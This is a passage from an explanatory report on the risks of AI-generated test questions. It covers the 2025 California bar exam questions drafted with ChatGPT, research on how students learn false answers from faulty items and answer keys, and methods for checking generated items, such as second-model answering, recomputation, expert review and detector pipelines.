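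Some of the flags point to faults unrelated to factual accuracy. Seven of the flagged AI questions did not have negative discrimination, and all seven counted towards scores. Judging from the answer shares in the petition, most were very easy or had wrong options that hardly anyone chose. One criminal law question was badly written because 87% of candidates chose the key, 13% chose one distractor and almost nobody chose the other two, but it may not contain a false statement.

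The six questions with negative discrimination are more suspicious. On one of them, 34% of candidates chose the answer marked correct and 50% chose another option. An error in the answer key could produce this pattern, but so could a second defensible answer or a subtle point that misled candidates who knew a lot of law. The petition reports how candidates answered but not the question's wording, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

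The most direct evidence of false content concerns questions that ChatGPT did not write. Shortly before the exam, the State Bar's subject-matter expert identified six questions as possibly wrong on the law. The petition's tables show that four came from Kaplan and two from the first-year exam.

This doesn't show that the AI questions were more accurate. Six out of 171 is 3.5%, and at that rate a set of 29 questions would have no errors about a third of the time. The count also depends on what one reviewer noticed.

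### What the reviewers missed

The State Bar had three checks on the questions: panels, a subject-matter expert and a trial run. The panels drew on 17 people, mostly law school staff and recently licensed lawyers, who reviewed the questions without knowing where they came from. Their task was to judge whether each question was legally accurate, unbiased and suitable for a new lawyer. The State Bar had set no written requirements for panellists, and its staff found many of them through personal contacts.

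Of the 29 questions that the State Bar later removed from scoring, the panels had found problems with 17 (59%) and passed the other 12. The auditor treats this as a weak result, though it is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 171 scored questions the panels had also criticised. If that was also 59%, the panels' verdicts did not predict which questions would be removed. Reviewers also revised questions after the panels met, so a question could have been removed for a flaw introduced after the panel saw it.

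A single expert then reviewed the questions in all seven subjects, in eight batches. NCBE uses two experts for each subject, or 14 in all. The State Bar's expert saw 25 of the 29 questions that were later removed, and approved all of them after making his own edits.

He did not see 23 of the exam's questions before the State Bar finalised it. Those questions had performed well in the November trial, and the State Bar left them unedited because it was short of time and any edit would have made their trial statistics useless. Twelve days before the exam, it asked him to review all 200 questions. He found 60 that needed small corrections, as well as the six with possible legal errors. By then, the State Bar had printed the exam materials and uploaded the questions, so it changed nothing.

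Two of the six questions with possible legal errors were among those 23, and they had been some of the best-performing questions in the trial. The State Bar of California told the court that an expert had reviewed every question before the exam, which is true only if that includes the review that came too late to change anything.

The trial covered 35 of the questions that appeared on the exam, so the other 165 had never been pretested. NCBE pretests all its questions by including 25 unscored ones in each exam. The State Bar also planned to leave 25 unscored, but it had to choose them after seeing the results. Of the 40 flagged questions, 19 counted toward candidates' scores, partly because the exam needed them to cover every topic. One of these 19 was an AI question that 18% of candidates got right, while 56% chose the same wrong option.

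### Why the pass rate rose

The final pass rate was 65.3%, nearly twice the usual rate for a February exam. It would have been about 36% without adjustments meant to make up for the failures of the online exam. In a survey after the exam, more than half of respondents said their computers had crashed or frozen, and many reported trouble with proctors.

| Adjustment | Effect on the pass rate, in percentage points |
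|---|---|
| Lower pass mark, and estimated scores for blank answers | +22 |
| Higher of two grades for each written answer | +5.4 |
| Essay score in place of a lower score on the performance test, a practical writing task | +1.9 |

None of these was a remedy for the AI questions, so the rise is not evidence of how much harm those questions did. The Law360 report *$1.35M Class Deal Reached Over Botched Calif. Bar Exam* describes a lawsuit, also about technical failures, that test takers brought against the company that supervised the exam.

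The lower pass mark may still have protected some people from bad questions. For the multiple-choice part, ACS had recommended 120 correct answers out of 171, and the State Bar's examiners' committee reduced this to 114. The six-mark reduction is nearly as large as the seven marks that the flagged AI questions that counted were worth. But it applied to everyone, including people who had got those questions right.

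### The State Bar's defence and its critics

The State Bar disclosed the use of AI in an April 2025 news release. The Associated Press article *California Bar admits it used AI to write questions* (Fortune, 2025) reports that its executive director, Leah Wilson, said the State Bar had confidence in the validity of the questions. In the petition, the State Bar reported a reliability of 0.89 for the multiple-choice section, above its target of 0.80. It also reported that the average discrimination of the scored questions was 0.18 for the AI questions, 0.21 for Kaplan's and 0.19 for the first-year questions.

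These averages leave out the questions that performed worst. The petition also lists the discrimination of every removed question, and with those included, the averages are about 0.13 for the AI questions and 0.18 for each of the other two groups. The State Bar's figures are a reasonable defence of the scores it gave people, but not of how it obtained the questions. The reliability figure is even weaker evidence about ChatGPT, since only 23 of the 171 scored questions were AI-written.

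Critics objected to who had written the questions and to the secrecy. Mary Basick, an assistant dean at UC Irvine's law school, called it "irresponsible and reckless" to use questions drafted by nonlawyers, according to the ABA Journal's *Some of California's troubled bar exam was drafted by nonlawyers*. She also said the practice materials from Kaplan and the State Bar had been full of errors. Martin Pritikin, dean of Purdue Global Law School, said candidates had been used as "unwitting guinea pigs".

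Both also saw a conflict of interest. Kaplan had to give up its bar-preparation business in California before it could write the exam, but ACS wrote questions, ran the panels that reviewed them, analysed the results, and recommended which questions should count and what the pass mark should be. Pritikin thought this gave ACS an obvious incentive to describe its own work favourably.

The results give only limited support to that suspicion. ACS flagged its own questions far more often than anyone else's, and it dropped every question with negative discrimination, whatever the source. It had more discretion over the next eight removals, none of which was an AI question. An innocent explanation is that ACS had written its questions for topics that were short of them, and dropping more would have left those topics short again. The auditor found only that ACS's several roles made it look as if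 it could have favoured its own questions, not that it had done so.

The auditor wrote that using AI to develop questions "was not inherently problematic". The Supreme Court had recommended in October 2024 that the State Bar look into new technologies, including AI. The auditor criticised staff for making a major change without a proper process, contract terms to ensure quality or the knowledge of their superiors. Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, said in the Associated Press report that AI could be useful for writing exam questions as long as experts in the subject vetted everything carefully.

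### What changed afterwards

The court ordered the State Bar to go back to the traditional multiple-choice format for the July 2025 exam, according to *Cal Bar admits it used AI to develop questions* (2025), a blog post that relays reports from the Los Angeles Times. The State Bar also began to change how it reviews questions:

- In June 2025, its examiners' committee approved a plan to recruit 21 subject-matter experts, three for each subject.
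- The committee also set minimum qualifications for panellists, which the court approved in December.
- Since November 2025, the State Bar's board has had to approve any use of AI to draft bar exam questions.

The auditor also recommended that, by the end of 2026, the State Bar adopt a standard review process for all questions, regardless of their source, with enough time to make corrections before the exam. It also recommended that the State Bar stop letting one contractor handle the writing, checking and scoring without independent review. The State Bar agreed to all the recommendations, although it disputed some of the findings.

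The State Bar may not need to write many more questions. On July 15, 2026, six days after the audit came out, the California Supreme Court decided that the state would switch to NCBE's new NextGen exam in July 2028, as Balassone (2026) reports in *California Supreme Court Approves Adoption of NextGen Uniform Bar Exam*. But the court also asked for a proposal, due by February 2027, for an additional California-specific test that would begin in July 2029. If that test has multiple-choice questions, the State Bar will again have to decide who writes them.

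## What students learn from false material

Students who take a practice quiz usually find out which answers the key counted as correct, unlike most bar exam candidates, and they take the quiz to remember what they find there. If some of it is false, they may remember that too. Psychologists have long studied a related problem, the wrong options that people write into tests on purpose, and education researchers have more recently studied the errors that chatbots make when they help students.

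### Wrong options that students remember

A four-option question shows students three false answers and one true one. In 1926, Remmers and Remmers coined the term "negative suggestion effect" for when students later believe a false statement because they saw it on a test. James and Storm (2025), in *Sorry, Am I Intruding?*, note that Remmers and Remmers did not find the effect in their own study, but McClusky did in 1934.

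Roediger and Marsh (2005), in *The positive and negative consequences of multiple-choice testing*, measured both the harm and the benefit of taking a multiple-choice test. Students read 18 short passages on subjects such as science, geography and animals. They then took a multiple-choice test on those passages and on 18 others they had not read. Each question had two, four or six options, one of them correct. Finally, the students answered the same questions without options, mixed with questions on facts the first test had left out. The instructions warned them not to guess.

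Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *The Power of Testing Memory*, give the results, shown here as percentages of answers on the final test.

| | Not on the first test | Two options | Four options | Six options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage read: correct answer | 40 | 67 | 61 | 61 |
| Passage read: wrong option given as the answer | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Passage not read: correct answer | 16 | 34 | 28 | 26 |
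| Passage not read: wrong option given as the answer | 6 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

The first column is a baseline, because students sometimes come up with the wrong answer on their own. When students had read the passage and each question had four options, the first test raised correct answers by 21 percentage points and wrong answers copied from the options by 4. When they had not read the passage, the increases were 12 and 7 points. With six options and an unread passage, the increases were 10 and 9 points, so students picked up almost as many errors as facts. Roediger and Karpicke suspect that ordinary exams do more harm, because they don't penalize guessing.

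They still recommend frequent testing, and Marsh, Roediger and colleagues also conclude in *The memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing* (2007) that the benefits outweigh the drawback. That conclusion depends on sound questions, and every question in the experiment had a correct option for students to remember. The Drexel question about rows and columns had none, so any answer a student remembered from it would have been wrong.

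A test's difficulty also affects what students learn from its wrong options. Butler, Marsh and colleagues (2006), in *When additional multiple-choice lures aid versus hinder*, found that extra wrong options improved later performance when students got nearly everything right on the first test, and harmed it when they did less well. In the Polish TIMSS trial, far more generated items than real ones were too difficult, so generated items may teach students more false answers even when their answer keys are correct.

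Psychologists disagree about why students come to believe wrong options. One explanation is familiarity, since Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino found in 1977 that people rated statements, true or false, as more likely to be true if they had read them before. A false date in a stem could then do harm even if nobody stops to think about it. Marsh and colleagues instead blame faulty reasoning, in which a student persuades himself that a wrong option is right and later remembers the conclusion. In that case, the main dangers are the option a student chooses and any explanation that makes it look right. Faulty reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because Brown, Schilling and Hockensmith (1999) found that false information affected later answers even when they had told people it was false.

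### Later tests and younger children

Quizzes matter most for exams that may come months later, but few of these experiments waited that long. Fazio, Agarwal and colleagues (2010), in *Memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing on immediate and delayed tests*, tested students immediately after they had studied and again a week later. Both the benefit and the harm were smaller after a week, but neither disappeared. They persisted most when the multiple-choice test was also delayed, as is usual in schools, where a quiz may follow the lesson by several days.

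Most of the evidence on young children concerns the correction of errors. Marsh, Fazio and Goswick (2012) found that feedback helped second graders (about age seven) correct errors they had made on a multiple-choice test. In a study by Carneiro, Lapa and Finn (2018), children guessed which word went with another, such as "paws" with "dog", usually guessed wrong, and then heard the right word. Kindergarteners and second graders remembered the pairs better when they made the wrong guess themselves than when the experimenter made it, but preschoolers did not. So a child of six or seven can benefit from making a mistake on a test if someone then gives them the right answer.

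### True/false tests

In a true/false test, a false statement appears without the correct version beside it. James and Storm ran three experiments with such tests on 408 students in California. Each student read a passage about Joan of Arc and another about Machu Picchu, and took a true/false test before reading one and after reading the other. The false statements differed from true ones by a word or short phrase. For example, one said that Joan took a vow of silence, when the passage said chastity. After a five-minute puzzle, the students had to supply the missing word.

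After each true/false answer, students saw nothing, the word "true" or "false", or that word with the correct fact, depending on the experiment. The table shows how often students' final answers repeated the false word, for facts they had seen as false statements.

| Feedback | Test after reading | Test before reading | Facts not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 13% | 3% |
| "True" or "false" only | 15% | 8% | 2–3% |
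| "False", with the correct fact | 4% | 2% | 2% |

Learning that a statement was false helped students only a little, and they also needed to hear what was true. Correct answers on the final test show the same pattern. Students given the full correction recalled 74% of the facts they had seen in false form and 52% of those that had not come up at all. Students given no feedback recalled 50% and 46%, respectively. Small differences between the experiments mean little, because each used different students, and the first took place in a laboratory and the last online. The final test also came only minutes later.

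Students who took the test after reading the passage repeated more falsehoods than those who took it first, although they scored better on the test itself. James and Storm suggest that people are more sceptical before reading, and afterwards try to fit each statement into what they have just learned. Students who read the passage second also see the correct fact last. Most practice quizzes come after the lesson, which is the order that led students to repeat more falsehoods.

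Students also tend to assume that a statement is true. Without feedback, they correctly judged 76% of the true statements but only 56% of the false ones. So when the answer key for a generated true/false item wrongly marks a false statement as true, it matches what many students were already inclined to think.

Multiple-choice practice may be better for learning than true/false practice when the items are sound. In *Supporting comprehension*, multiple-choice practice improved understanding more than rereading the text did, but true/false practice did not. The suggested reason is that students know exactly one option is right, so they compare the options to work out which. When no option is right, the same reasoning misleads them, because a student who correctly rules out three false options will conclude that the fourth is true.

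### What a wrong key does to feedback

In *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects* (2008), Butler and Roediger had students study passages and take a multiple-choice test with immediate feedback, delayed feedback or none. On a later test without answer options, both kinds of feedback increased the share of correct answers and reduced the share that repeated a wrong option. In *Learning from the Test* (2014), Marsh and Cantor reviewed other remedies, including offering fewer wrong options and making them less plausible. They concluded that telling students the correct answers after the test was both the simplest remedy and the best.

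A teacher can follow this advice only if the answer key is right. In the item on Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize, for example, the key is 1912, although the correct year, 1911, is among the options.

| Student's choice | No feedback | Feedback from a correct key | Feedback from the wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | right answer stands | right answer confirmed | right answer replaced by 1912 |
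| 1912 | error stands | error corrected | error confirmed |
| 1903 or 1921 | error stands | error corrected | one error replaced by another |

If students never see the incorrect answer key, some of them lose a mark, but the error does not affect what they believe about Curie, because they have seen the same four dates they would have seen with a correct key. If they do see the key, none of them gets support for the right answer, and those who knew it are worse off than if they had received no feedback.

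Explaining a false answer probably makes students more likely to learn it. In James and Storm's experiments, the most effective correction was a full sentence stating the fact, and a hallucinated explanation has the same form: "The correct answer is 1912, when Curie received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry." If students absorb false corrections as readily as true ones, the kind of feedback that best protects them from ordinary distractors would do the most harm when it is false. This is an inference, because James and Storm gave only true corrections. A student who is sure of the date may also reject the explanation.

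Feedback also fails to correct some errors, because giving students the right answers protects them only from errors in the answer options. If a question wrongly states that Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1912 and then asks where she was born, the feedback will confirm that the answer is Warsaw but won't correct the date. It also won't correct a false sentence in a reading passage if no question asks about it.

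### Experiments with faulty AI help

Researchers have deliberately exposed learners to chatbot errors, with results that seem to conflict. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built an introductory statistics chatbot that was programmed to make particular factual errors. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could use the chatbot as they liked, along with an online textbook and search engines. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

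Students learning from a chatbot that made errors had, on average, about a 15% chance of successfully reporting one, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Tiffany Li's university. Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed people's learning and their confidence in their own ability. The study was quasi-experimental, so the comparison depends partly on how well the statistical analysis allowed for differences between the groups.

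Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues reported a much milder result the same year in *When LLMs Hallucinate*. They randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and gave each learner twelve mathematics problems. Three groups received feedback from a language model, with hallucinated errors in none, half or all of it. The fourth received no feedback. Learning gain was the difference between learners' scores on the same questions before and after each lesson.

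The group whose feedback was always wrong and the group whose feedback was always right both improved significantly, and by more than the group with no feedback. The learners with entirely wrong feedback were more confused and spent longer on the problems. Steinbach and colleagues think these learners noticed the errors and learned by working out what was wrong. The published summary reports no significant gain for the group with errors in half of its feedback, which is odd if errors do harm in proportion to their number.

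A second mathematics study had similar results. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues gave some learners explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. These learners' gains fell between those of learners who saw only the correct answer and learners who saw correct explanations.

### Why the results differ

The two 2025 experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

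| | Li and colleagues | Steinbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | statistics | mathematics |
| Errors | a factual error designed for each topic | hallucinations in feedback on problems |
| Comparison | an accurate chatbot | no feedback |
| Headline measure | correct answers during practice | improvement from pretest to post-test |
| Delay before the measure | none | short |

Much of the gap in Li's practice scores may come from how performance was measured. Someone who trusts a wrong reply gets the problem wrong immediately, whether or not they remember the reply an hour later. The fall of about 35 percentage points therefore shows how far people relied on the chatbot, not how much knowledge they lost. A post-test is better evidence of learning, though neither study shows what people believed a month later.

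The conclusion also depends on the comparison group. Wrong feedback can easily be better than no feedback, because it may still set out the method and prompt the learner to try again. Matching correct feedback is a harder test, and Steinbach and colleagues do not report in their summary how the two groups compared.

Whether learners can catch an error also depends on its type. They can redo a calculation and see that 12 divided by 3 is not 5, but they have to know or look up the year of Curie's second prize or the definition of a statistical term. A faulty worked solution in a mathematics quiz is therefore more like Steinbach's feedback, and a wrong key in a history quiz is more like Li's errors.

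I would expect frequency to matter as well, but no: the evidence for that is thin.

This conclusion is based on the group that got errors in half of its feedback. Learners soon have reason to distrust feedback that is always wrong, but when only half is wrong, they have to judge each piece separately. Generated test material is usually mostly right, so students have even less reason to suspect it, but neither experiment tested an error rate as low as one in twenty.

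Teachers sometimes use errors deliberately. Nagashima (2026) cites research in which students who found and corrected mistakes in a worked solution understood the subject better than students who studied only correct solutions. The paper argues that the effect of an error depends on how learners engage with it. Students in those exercises know they are looking for a mistake, but a student reading an answer key has not been told to look for one.

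How many errors students meet depends heavily on the task. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British classrooms, human tutors checked 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, and flagged factual errors in five of them (0.1%). One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3. Errors were much more common in *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), in which Google's Gemini helped children with Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks. Of 1,170 classroom replies, 555 came when the child's program contained a mistake, and 371 of those (67%) missed it. One reply wrongly confirmed that some blocks were correctly nested. Another 48 replies diagnosed mistakes that did not exist.

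### Whether students notice

Engineering students did far better than Li's learners when the task was to judge an answer. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 students four physics problems with solutions by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025; two of the solutions were correct and two were wrong. The students accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 cases (7.9%) and rejected a correct one in 16 of 76 (21.1%).

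These students had taken a relevant course, and they answered explicit survey questions about whether each solution was correct. Li's learners were new to their subject and were doing a task other than checking for errors. A practice quiz is closer to Li's study, since students use the answer key to check their own work rather than to look for errors in it.

Even students as sceptical as the engineers would reject many correct answers. If 5 of 100 quiz items had a wrong key and students judged them as accurately as the engineers did, they would reject nearly all of the five, along with about 20 of the 95 sound ones. About four out of five of their complaints to a teacher would be mistaken, and students who did not complain would have discarded about 20 correct answers.

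Li's participants gave several reasons for accepting errors. Some checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which helps beginners little because they have little knowledge to compare it with. Others assumed the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were, partly because its replies were fluent and sounded confident. Learners who trusted the chatbot less were more likely to report its errors correctly.

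An answer key has more authority than a chatbot, so students may be even slower to doubt it. False output can also lead students to doubt sound material. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a chatbot that repeatedly failed to correct faulty code and eventually replied that the code had no faults and the exercise therefore had no solution, although the exercise was sound. Programming students can test their code by running it, but students can't check a date or a definition that way.

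Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer engineering students about hallucinations they had seen. Nearly a quarter of the comments about specific problems concerned wrong or invented sources. One student asked for a scientist's biography and later found that some details were made up. These accounts include only the errors that students noticed, so they are weak evidence of how many went unnoticed.

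In slightly more than half of the comments on detection, students described judging by impression, for example because an answer seemed illogical, too general or far from what they expected. That would catch an absurd explanation but not a date that is off by one year. In the rest, students described checking the answer, usually against lecture slides, a book or another outside source. Some students asked the model the same question again, which works only if the model does not repeat the same error. Deutsch and Oca's survey used two wrong solutions, both of which GPT-5.1 had produced in most of its repeated attempts.

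Many students also thought of a language model as a search engine that makes something up when its database has no answer. Someone who believes this may expect errors only on obscure subjects, and so trust an AI-generated quiz on a common subject like photosynthesis too much.

### Shorter answers and warnings

Changing how material is presented might help students spot errors. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested two changes to a chatbot for science and mathematics. Shorter replies helped learners detect logical errors but did not lead them to consult other sources more often. Expressing uncertainty in every reply made learners less likely to adopt wrong answers but had mixed effects on how much they learned.

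The second result is understandable because a warning on every reply doesn't show which ones are wrong. Learners who take it seriously also benefit less from the correct replies. Li and colleagues conclude that the signal needs to be more credible. For a quiz, a general notice that "AI-generated answers may contain mistakes" has the same weakness, while a note on the three answer keys that a checker could not confirm would show students where to look. Short explanations are easier to recommend because they leave less room for errors in reasoning to go unnoticed, though they can still contain a wrong date.

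### Who is most affected

Students who know least about the subject are the most vulnerable to false material. In Roediger and Marsh's experiment, students repeated wrong options in their answers more often when they had not read the passage. In Li's study, practice scores dropped more among learners with less prior knowledge when the chatbot made errors. In Steinbach's experiment, learners who knew more were better at recognising wrong feedback, although prior knowledge made no significant difference to how much they gained.

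Li's team also found that practice scores dropped more for female participants than for male ones. Non-native speakers of English and people with less experience with chatbots were less likely to report errors. These comparisons come from one sample of 177 people, and the reasons for the differences are uncertain. The finding about language would matter for tests of English, where nearly every test taker is a non-native speaker.

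The evidence on experience with AI is inconsistent. Deutsch and Oca found that students who used AI more often judged the four solutions less accurately (a correlation of −0.36). More confident students may also have been less accurate, though that result could be due to chance. The accuracy measure counted both accepting wrong solutions and rejecting correct ones, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions. The correlation therefore does not show that frequent users are more gullible, and they may instead have been too suspicious.

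Li suggests keeping chatbots away from students who are new to a concept and introducing them when students revise for a test and know enough to catch errors. James and Storm's results complicate this advice for quizzes, because students repeated fewer falsehoods when the quiz came before the reading. The results are compatible with Li's advice if the reading is reliable, because it then corrects errors that students could not spot in an earlier quiz. Students who take the quiz after the reading can spot more errors, but they may not read anything later that corrects the ones they miss.

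### An experiment on hallucinated test items

Some of the studies described here examined distractors that people wrote for tests with correct keys, and others examined errors in conversation with a chatbot or in feedback on mathematics problems. None gave students test items with hallucinated keys and then measured what the students believed. The conclusion that a wrong key teaches students a false answer is therefore an inference from both kinds of study, and a direct experiment could confirm it or show that it is exaggerated.

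Such an experiment would need several versions of each item, all about the same fact:

- a correct key and a correct explanation
- a wrong key without an explanation
- a wrong key with an explanation that supports it
- a correct key with a false statement in the explanation
- a correct key with a false statement in the stem

The errors should come from drafts that a language model wrote and reviewers rejected, since errors invented by researchers may be easier or harder to notice. A computer would assign the versions at random, so that every fact appears in each version for some students and not at all for others. Each student's answers about the facts they had not seen would give the baseline, as in Roediger and Marsh's study. Another group would take the test without seeing the keys. If the argument about feedback is right, a wrong key should not affect that group's later answers.

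Students would answer questions without answer choices a week later and again after a month, and say how sure they were. The researchers should also vary the share of faulty items, so that one in twenty is faulty for some students and half are faulty for others. If students learn more falsehoods per faulty item when errors are rare, that would support the idea that frequent errors put them on their guard.

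The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 8% of students give a particular false answer after a sound item, and that a fault doubles this to 16%. The 8% figure comes from Roediger and Marsh's four-option questions on passages that students had read. Researchers would need about 255 answers to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each student answered 40 items and one in twenty were faulty, each would see two faulty items. Testing the four kinds of fault would therefore take about 510 students in the group with rare errors.

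Everyone would need to receive the correct answers at the end. Even after a full correction, James and Storm's students still repeated 4% of the false statements, twice the rate for facts that had not come up. The items should therefore cover facts like the year of a Nobel Prize, not the dose of a medicine.

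## Checking generated test material and estimating the harm

A test developer has five main ways to keep false statements away from students: giving the model a trusted source, having a second model answer each item without seeing the key, recomputing numerical answers with a program, asking an expert, and trying the item on test takers. The invented item below contains both a fact and a calculation, so it shows where each check works and where it fails.

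- Stem: Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize in 1903. How many years later did she win her second?
- Options: (a) 7, (b) 8, (c) 9, (d) 12
- Key: (c)
- Explanation: Curie won her second prize in 1912, and 1912 − 1903 = 9.

The second prize came in 1911, so the right answer is 8.

### Writing from a trusted source

If the developer supplies a reliable biography, the model can copy the year 1911 and the fault will probably never arise. With a whole textbook, a program first has to find the right extract. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* gives the details of one such search. The program split open textbooks into extracts and compared each one with a real SAT question that the new item was meant to resemble. It measured how close the extract was in meaning to the question's labels (its topic and skill) and to its content (the question and its worked solution), and combined the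 two:

score = 0.3 × similarity to labels + 0.7 × similarity to content

An extract with similarities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.55, and one with 0.5 and 0.8 scores 0.71, so the program would choose the second. Each extract also had to make sense on its own. If one begins "as shown above", a model given only the extract may invent the missing text.

A high score means that the extract is about the right subject, but the extract may still lack the fact that the item needs or state it wrongly. The model also has to look beyond the source for many distractors, and it can misread the text it is given. An easy additional check is to have the model copy out the sentence that supports the key, then search the source for that exact sentence. This exposes invented quotations, but not genuine sentences that the model has misunderstood.

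### Answering without the key

A second model receives the stem and the options, but not the key or the explanation. If it uses the correct year, 1911, it answers 8, and the developer sees that this doesn't match the key. A model given the explanation first might only confirm that 1912 − 1903 is 9, without checking the year.

If the second model must choose one letter, it will choose one even when no option is right, as the Drexel model did when it wrote its key. The developer should allow the answers "none" and "more than one", or ask the model to judge each option separately. For a reading item, the second model should answer once with the passage and once without it. If the answers differ, the passage may contain a false statement.

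This check does not cover the explanation, which needs a separate check, or a false premise that does not affect the answer. It also produces false alarms, because the second model gets some hard items wrong. A developer who discards every item on which the two disagree will lose sound items, more of them hard than easy.

### Recomputing the answer

Programs do not make slips in arithmetic, so a program would have found that the right answer to the item about Mrs Kowalska's fruit was missing. Running the line of Python in the Drexel item would have exposed its four wrong options. A program can also check for duplicate options, which would have caught the item that offered 579 twice.

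The Curie item passes this check because 1912 − 1903 is 9. The program checks the subtraction but not the year. It can also correctly carry out the wrong calculation. In the 1982 SAT item about the rolling circle, a program that divided one circumference by the other would have returned 3, which was the intended answer but wrong. If the model that wrote the item also writes the program, it will probably misread the problem in the same way both times. A person should check the set-up, or a different model should write the program from the stem alone.

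### Expert review and pretesting

An expert can recognise faults that the automatic checks handle badly, such as an outdated treatment, a second defensible answer or a diagnosis that is possible but not the most likely. Experts will catch the wrong year in the Curie item only if they know the correct year or look it up. Reviewers should answer each item before they see its key, for the same reason the second model should. They also need time to check facts, which California's reviewers lacked.

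Pretesting shows how an item works in practice. If strong students know that Curie won in 1911, they will choose 8, and the item will have negative discrimination. If hardly anyone knows, most people will guess, and the item will merely look hard. Pretesting also shows which distractors nobody chooses, something experts often misjudge. It cannot expose a mistake that nearly all test takers share. It also gives no information about the explanation, because test takers haven't seen it when they answer.

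It also needs a few hundred people per item, so it suits an examining board better than a teacher. The developer of a practice app can collect the same statistics after release, but by then students have already seen the faulty answer keys.

### A pipeline that revises its own items

Several of these checks can run automatically in a loop. In Wang and Katsaggelos's January 2026 pipeline, a generator program writes an item with its options, key and explanation. Detector programs look for the four types of fault in their score and send criticisms back to the generator, which revises the item. Each detector also selects which type of fault to look for next, or ends the process.

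The sample consisted of science and mathematics questions in the style of the Advanced Placement exams, which US high school students take for college credit. The first of seven rounds removed about half of the hallucinations. At that rate, fewer than 1% would have remained after the seventh. The published total reduction is over 90%. If it was only slightly over 90%, each later round removed about a quarter of the remaining hallucinations on average, as one would expect if the first round dealt with the easy cases.

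Wang and Katsaggelos argue that the detector makes fewer mistakes than the generator because it judges a finished item as a whole. This is plausible and fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that judging a text is no harder than generating one. But the mistakes the detector does make may be ones the generator also makes. The generator revises each item until the detector finds no faults, so any faults that remain are ones the detector misses. Without human checking, nobody knows how many remain.

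The loop also ends when the hallucination score barely changes between rounds, even if the score is still high. An item can therefore leave the pipeline with a fault that the detector found but the generator failed to fix. A developer should discard such items.

The pipeline ran on GPT-4.1-nano, which cost $0.10 per million tokens, compared with $1.10 for the reasoning model o3-mini. Repeated passes reduce this saving. A first draft and seven rounds of checking and revising take fifteen passes, which would cost more than a single o3-mini pass if all passes were the same length. Items that need only one or two rounds are still cheaper.

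### Sorting a thousand items

Suppose a model writes 1,000 items, 50 of which are faulty. A detector catches 90% of the faulty items and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

About two thirds of the 140 flagged items are sound. The developer can still discard all of them because drafts from a model cost almost nothing, though it would be a serious waste if people had written them. Only five of the remaining 860 items are faulty, which reduces the share of faulty items from 5% to 0.6%.

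Reviewing the flagged items by hand, instead of discarding them all, keeps more sound items but lets some faulty ones back in. Suppose an expert spends ten minutes on each flagged item, approves all the sound ones and recognises 80% of the faulty ones. The review takes about 23 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000 items. The expert restores the 95 sound items and 9 faulty ones, so the final set has 964 items, 14 of them faulty. That is about a hundred more items than the developer would have after discarding everything flagged, and nearly three times as many faulty ones.

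Discarding flagged items also changes what the test covers, because detectors tend to flag items that are hard, unusual or dependent on a best answer rather than a provable one. Removing all of these from a medical test would make it more accurate but worse at measuring the ability to make a diagnosis.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A second detector with the same error rates would catch 90% of the remaining five faults, leaving half a faulty item on average, if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. That assumption is optimistic because models learn from much of the same text, and it fails most obviously when the same model writes and checks the items. If the model has learned that Curie won in 1912, it will write the wrong answer key and then mark it correct.

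The next table covers a hypothetical case in which the generator and the detector share some of the mistakes behind the 50 faults. The detector misses every fault that comes from a shared mistake and still catches 90% of the others.

| Faults from shared mistakes | Items flagged | Faulty items that pass | Share of passed items that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 131 | 14 | 1.6% |
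| 20 | 122 | 23 | 2.6% |
| 40 | 104 | 41 | 4.6% |

With 40 shared mistakes, the check has hardly any effect. The developer would not learn this from the number of flags, because a worse detector flags less, and the developer could mistake the drop for better drafts. Running the same detector again would not help, since it would miss the same 40 faults.

There is some evidence that models favour test questions written by models. In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*, Gemini gave real SAT questions an average of 4.80 out of 5 across all 24 criteria, compared with 4.89 for its own questions and 4.82 for those of GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano also rated both generated sets slightly above the real one. The paper attributes this to generated questions matching the phrasing and format that the judges prefer, though damaged SAT questions also lowered some of the ratings. Preferring a style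 is different from sharing a factual error, but high marks from such a judge are still weak evidence that an answer key is right.

A check that doesn't depend on a language model's knowledge, such as a calculation, a search of the source or a person with a reference book, is more likely to catch the first model's errors. The developer should also have people solve a random sample of the items that passed. If an expert checks 100 of the 860 unflagged items and finds no fault, the other 760 could still include 20 faulty ones.

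### Estimating the harm of what remains

No set of checks removes every fault, so the developer has to decide whether those that remain are tolerable. A rough estimate is

uncorrected cases = F × N × h × (1 − n × r)

- F is the number of faulty items.
- N is the number of people who answer each one.
- h is the share of those people whom the fault harms.
- n is the chance that somebody notices the fault in time to act.
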